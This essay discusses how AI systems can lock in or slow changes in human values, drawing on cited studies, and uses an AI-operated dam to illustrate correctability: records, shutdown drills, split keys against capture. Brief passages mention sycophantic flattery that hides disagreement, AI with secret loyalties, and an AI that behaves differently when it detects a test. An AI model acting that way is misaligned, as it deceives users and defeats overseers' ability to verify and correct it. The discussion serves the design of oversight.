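Influence could build up if a system learns from people's views, repeats those views to them, and then learns from them again. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), this loop works like a rumour. A resident tells the AI that the river is safe, the AI repeats it to the whole valley, and the resident takes this as independent confirmation, so she counts her own opinion twice.

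Qiu and colleagues model a group of people who each keep measuring some unknown quantity and also consult one AI, which learns only from them. Everyone becomes confident of a wrong answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as no less reliable than one's own. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to bring the product above 1. If the product is below 1, people converge on the truth through their own measurements. The threshold looks easy to cross in a large population, but people may trust a system less when it represents more people. The mathematics also assumes that a true answer exists. There is one for a river's peak flow, but it is much less clear that there is one for the right balance between fish and electricity.

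They then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people with opinions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" whose views came from the agents. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can occur in natural language. However, the agents were copies of one small model, were instructed how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence from the world.

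Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend changed when a new version arrived. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three updates they could test. Over the whole year, though, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

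Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The measure is also only indirectly related to values, since a user who asks about fewer topics may have learned what the chatbot is good at without changing her mind about anything.

### Falling behind a changing world

A system that tracks people's values can also slow changes in those values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose personal assistants infer their values from past behaviour. Each assistant draws its user towards the values it has inferred, which are always slightly out of date. Meanwhile, social conditions change, and so do the values that would best suit them.

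In the simplest version, with one person and steady change, the equations reduce to a short result. The assistant multiplies the person's lag behind the changing conditions by

1 + (assistant's influence ÷ assistant's learning speed)

At the model's standard settings, the assistant's influence and learning rates are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. If its influence were five times as strong, the lag would be six times as long as without an assistant. If it instead learned five times as fast, the lag would be only 20% longer than without one.

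People in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not either is up to date. After a sudden change in the world, a person and an assistant can therefore keep trusting each other while both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides disagreement that might have warned the person.

Their remedy is an assistant that weakens its influence and learns faster when the user has fallen behind. This works well in the simulation because the program contains a record of which values suit current conditions, which no real assistant would have. If a society were becoming crueller, someone who lagged behind it might be most worth listening to, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

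People's answers also vary for no good reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that participants changed their response to the same moral scenario about 6–20% of the time. A system that adjusted to every changed answer would often be responding to inattention or mood.

### Trying to predict moral progress

If a system could predict how people's values will change, it wouldn't have to wait for the change to happen. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make this testable. They trained 18 language models on historical texts, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time. They set three tasks for methods of training AI, which were to follow values from century to century, predict later values from earlier ones, and help values improve when the AI and the people influence each other.

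One approach retrained the AI on each century's values. Others extended past trends into the future. Extending the latest trend in a straight line generally did worse than retraining or a more complex forecast, but the researchers call their results exploratory and far from conclusive. Nearly all the documents were in English, and the models reflected historical values only to a limited extent.

Another problem is that the scoring in the last two tasks counts later values as progress by definition, since an AI scores higher the closer it brings values to those of later centuries. That seems right for the abolition of slavery, but a method that learned from the past in this way could not detect a century in which morality got worse.

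Later researchers have mostly turned from forecasting values to studying how values change. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups *ProgressGym* with work that judges an AI by how well it satisfies different people over a whole course of events instead of at a single moment. Tomašev and colleagues likewise ask how AI might slow or distort moral change, without trying to say where that change should lead.

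### Leaving good futures within reach

In "Viatopia", MacAskill also avoids predicting what the best future would be. He defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He gives the analogy of a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when advanced AI creates many large problems at once, because people still have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser. A viatopia would keep a wide range of futures possible and help people reflect on their values. It would also need to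 be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

The last condition is in tension with the first, because later people may be unable to change each protection against being overturned. The list of shared goods is also not quite as neutral as it sounds, since someone who thinks people should live simply may not regard more wealth and technology as helpful. MacAskill calls the list provisional, and the idea is more useful as a test for particular decisions than as a complete plan.

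At the dam, it supports the same choice as Barry's view of what we owe later people, which is to keep the balance between fish and electricity adjustable and make sure the fish survive. Being able to change the setting in year fifty won't help residents if the first ten years of operation wipe out the only population of a species.

Commitments can also have an end date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a period such as twenty years unless people renew them. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Five years later they started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect after another four years. The dam's settings for fish and electricity could expire in the same way, but the software must keep operating the gates if nobody renews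 the settings, so it could return to a cautious default until someone does.

### What an adjustable design is worth

A simple invented example shows when it pays to keep a system adjustable. Suppose a fixed design is worth 100 points if later people share our values and −100 if they don't. An adjustable design costs 20 points more, but later people can set it to suit themselves, so it is worth 80 either way. If *p* is the probability that they share our values, the expected values are:

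- fixed design: 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100
- adjustable design: 100 − 20 = 80

The two are equal when *p* is 90%, so the adjustable design is better unless we are more than 90% sure that later people will agree with us. We might be that sure they will share our wish not to drown, but it would be rash to be that sure they will share our views on the proper treatment of animals.

But whoever can adjust the system can also misuse it. Suppose a bad actor captures the power to adjust it with probability *q*, which turns the 100 points into −100. The adjustable design is then worth 80 − 200*q*. If later people are 80% likely to share our values, the fixed design is worth 60, so the adjustable one is better only if *q* is below 10%. More generally, the adjustable design is better only if the chance that later people disagree with us exceeds the chance of capture by more than ten percentage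 points.

That standard is hard to meet over a long life. Keeping the chance of capture below 10% over fifty years requires a yearly chance below about 0.2%. At 1% a year, the fifty-year chance is almost 40%, and the adjustable design would be better only if later people were about as likely to disagree with us as to agree. More effort on protection can change which design is better. If the chance of capture is 12%, the adjustable design is worth 56 points, less than the fixed one. If another 5 points of effort halves that chance, the adjustable design is worth 63, more than the fixed one.

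The example also assumes that later people can use the adjustment. Suppose, ignoring capture, that when they disagree with us they succeed in changing the system with probability *r*. With an 80% chance of shared values, the adjustable design is worth 40 + 40*r*, so it beats the fixed one only if they succeed more than half the time. If nobody can find or operate the control, the adjustable design works like a fixed one but costs more.

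The figures favour the fixed design too much in one respect, because a bad actor might seize or replace that design too. The figures are also based on one choice for the whole system, but the team can make some parts harder to change than others. It could make the limit on how fast the gates release water very hard to change, and the balance between fish and electricity fairly easy to change. Changing the limit should still be possible, since the town may one day build higher walls or move.

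### What correctability requires in practice

Tomašev and colleagues point out that human control requires both the power to override an AI system and the ability to notice when an override is necessary. Future people therefore need information as well as a way to override the system. The table lists five requirements for the dam, with a way to check each one after the developer has left.

| Requirement | What the dam needs | What would show it works without the developer |
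|---|---|---|
| Records | The purpose of each rule, known faults and every later change | Engineers new to the system can explain why the gates moved during a past flood |
| Access | Source code, passwords, spare parts and the legal right to use them | They can rebuild and install the software after the developer's accounts and servers have closed |
| Tests people can rerun | Simulated floods, with expected results and the reasons for them | The tests catch a fault that an inspector has secretly added |
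| Shutdown | A way to disable the AI and work the gates by hand | Staff can take over during a simulated flood before the water reaches the town |
| A rule on who may change what | Separate permissions for daily settings, the river's purpose and safety limits | The right people can make a change, and inspectors posing as intruders can't |

Tests can preserve old values without anyone noticing. If a test passes only when the software puts electricity first, a later engineer may mistake a deliberate change in priorities for a fault. The team should keep tests of shared needs, such as staying below the flood limit, separate from tests that depend on how today's owner wants to use the river.

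Shutdown also needs care, because switching off the dam's software during a flood could be worse than leaving it on. The dam needs a safe state to return to and people who can manage it. With a published model, each user can shut down only their own copy. With an AI-enforced constitution, inspectors would have to propose a lawful amendment that conflicts with the AI's original goals and see whether it complied. Compliance would be weak evidence if the AI could tell a test from a real amendment.

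The rule on who may change what has to guard against capture without making changes impossible. Suppose the owner, a regulator and a residents' council could hold keys to the dam's safety limits. Each has a 10% chance of falling under a bad actor's control and, separately, a 10% chance of being unable to act when people need a change.

| Who must agree | Chance a bad actor can make a change | Chance a needed change is blocked because keyholders can't act |
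|---|---|---|
| One body, acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two bodies | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two of three does well on both counts, but only if the bodies are independent. A government that controlled all three could capture them together. In "How to Make the Future Better", MacAskill recommends similar precautions against people who might use AI to seize a country, including buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, and limiting what even a company's senior executives can access. He also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties. Dividing the keys would not reveal these loyalties, so the inspectors need to examine the software too.

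Ten successful drills out of ten would be weak evidence that newcomers can correct and shut down the system, because the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. About sixty successes in a row would lower that figure to 5%. Sixty dams with similar software could complete that many drills in a year if each held one, while a single dam drilling once a year would need sixty years. The most convincing results would come from dams whose developers had already closed, because nobody there could phone the person who wrote the code for help.
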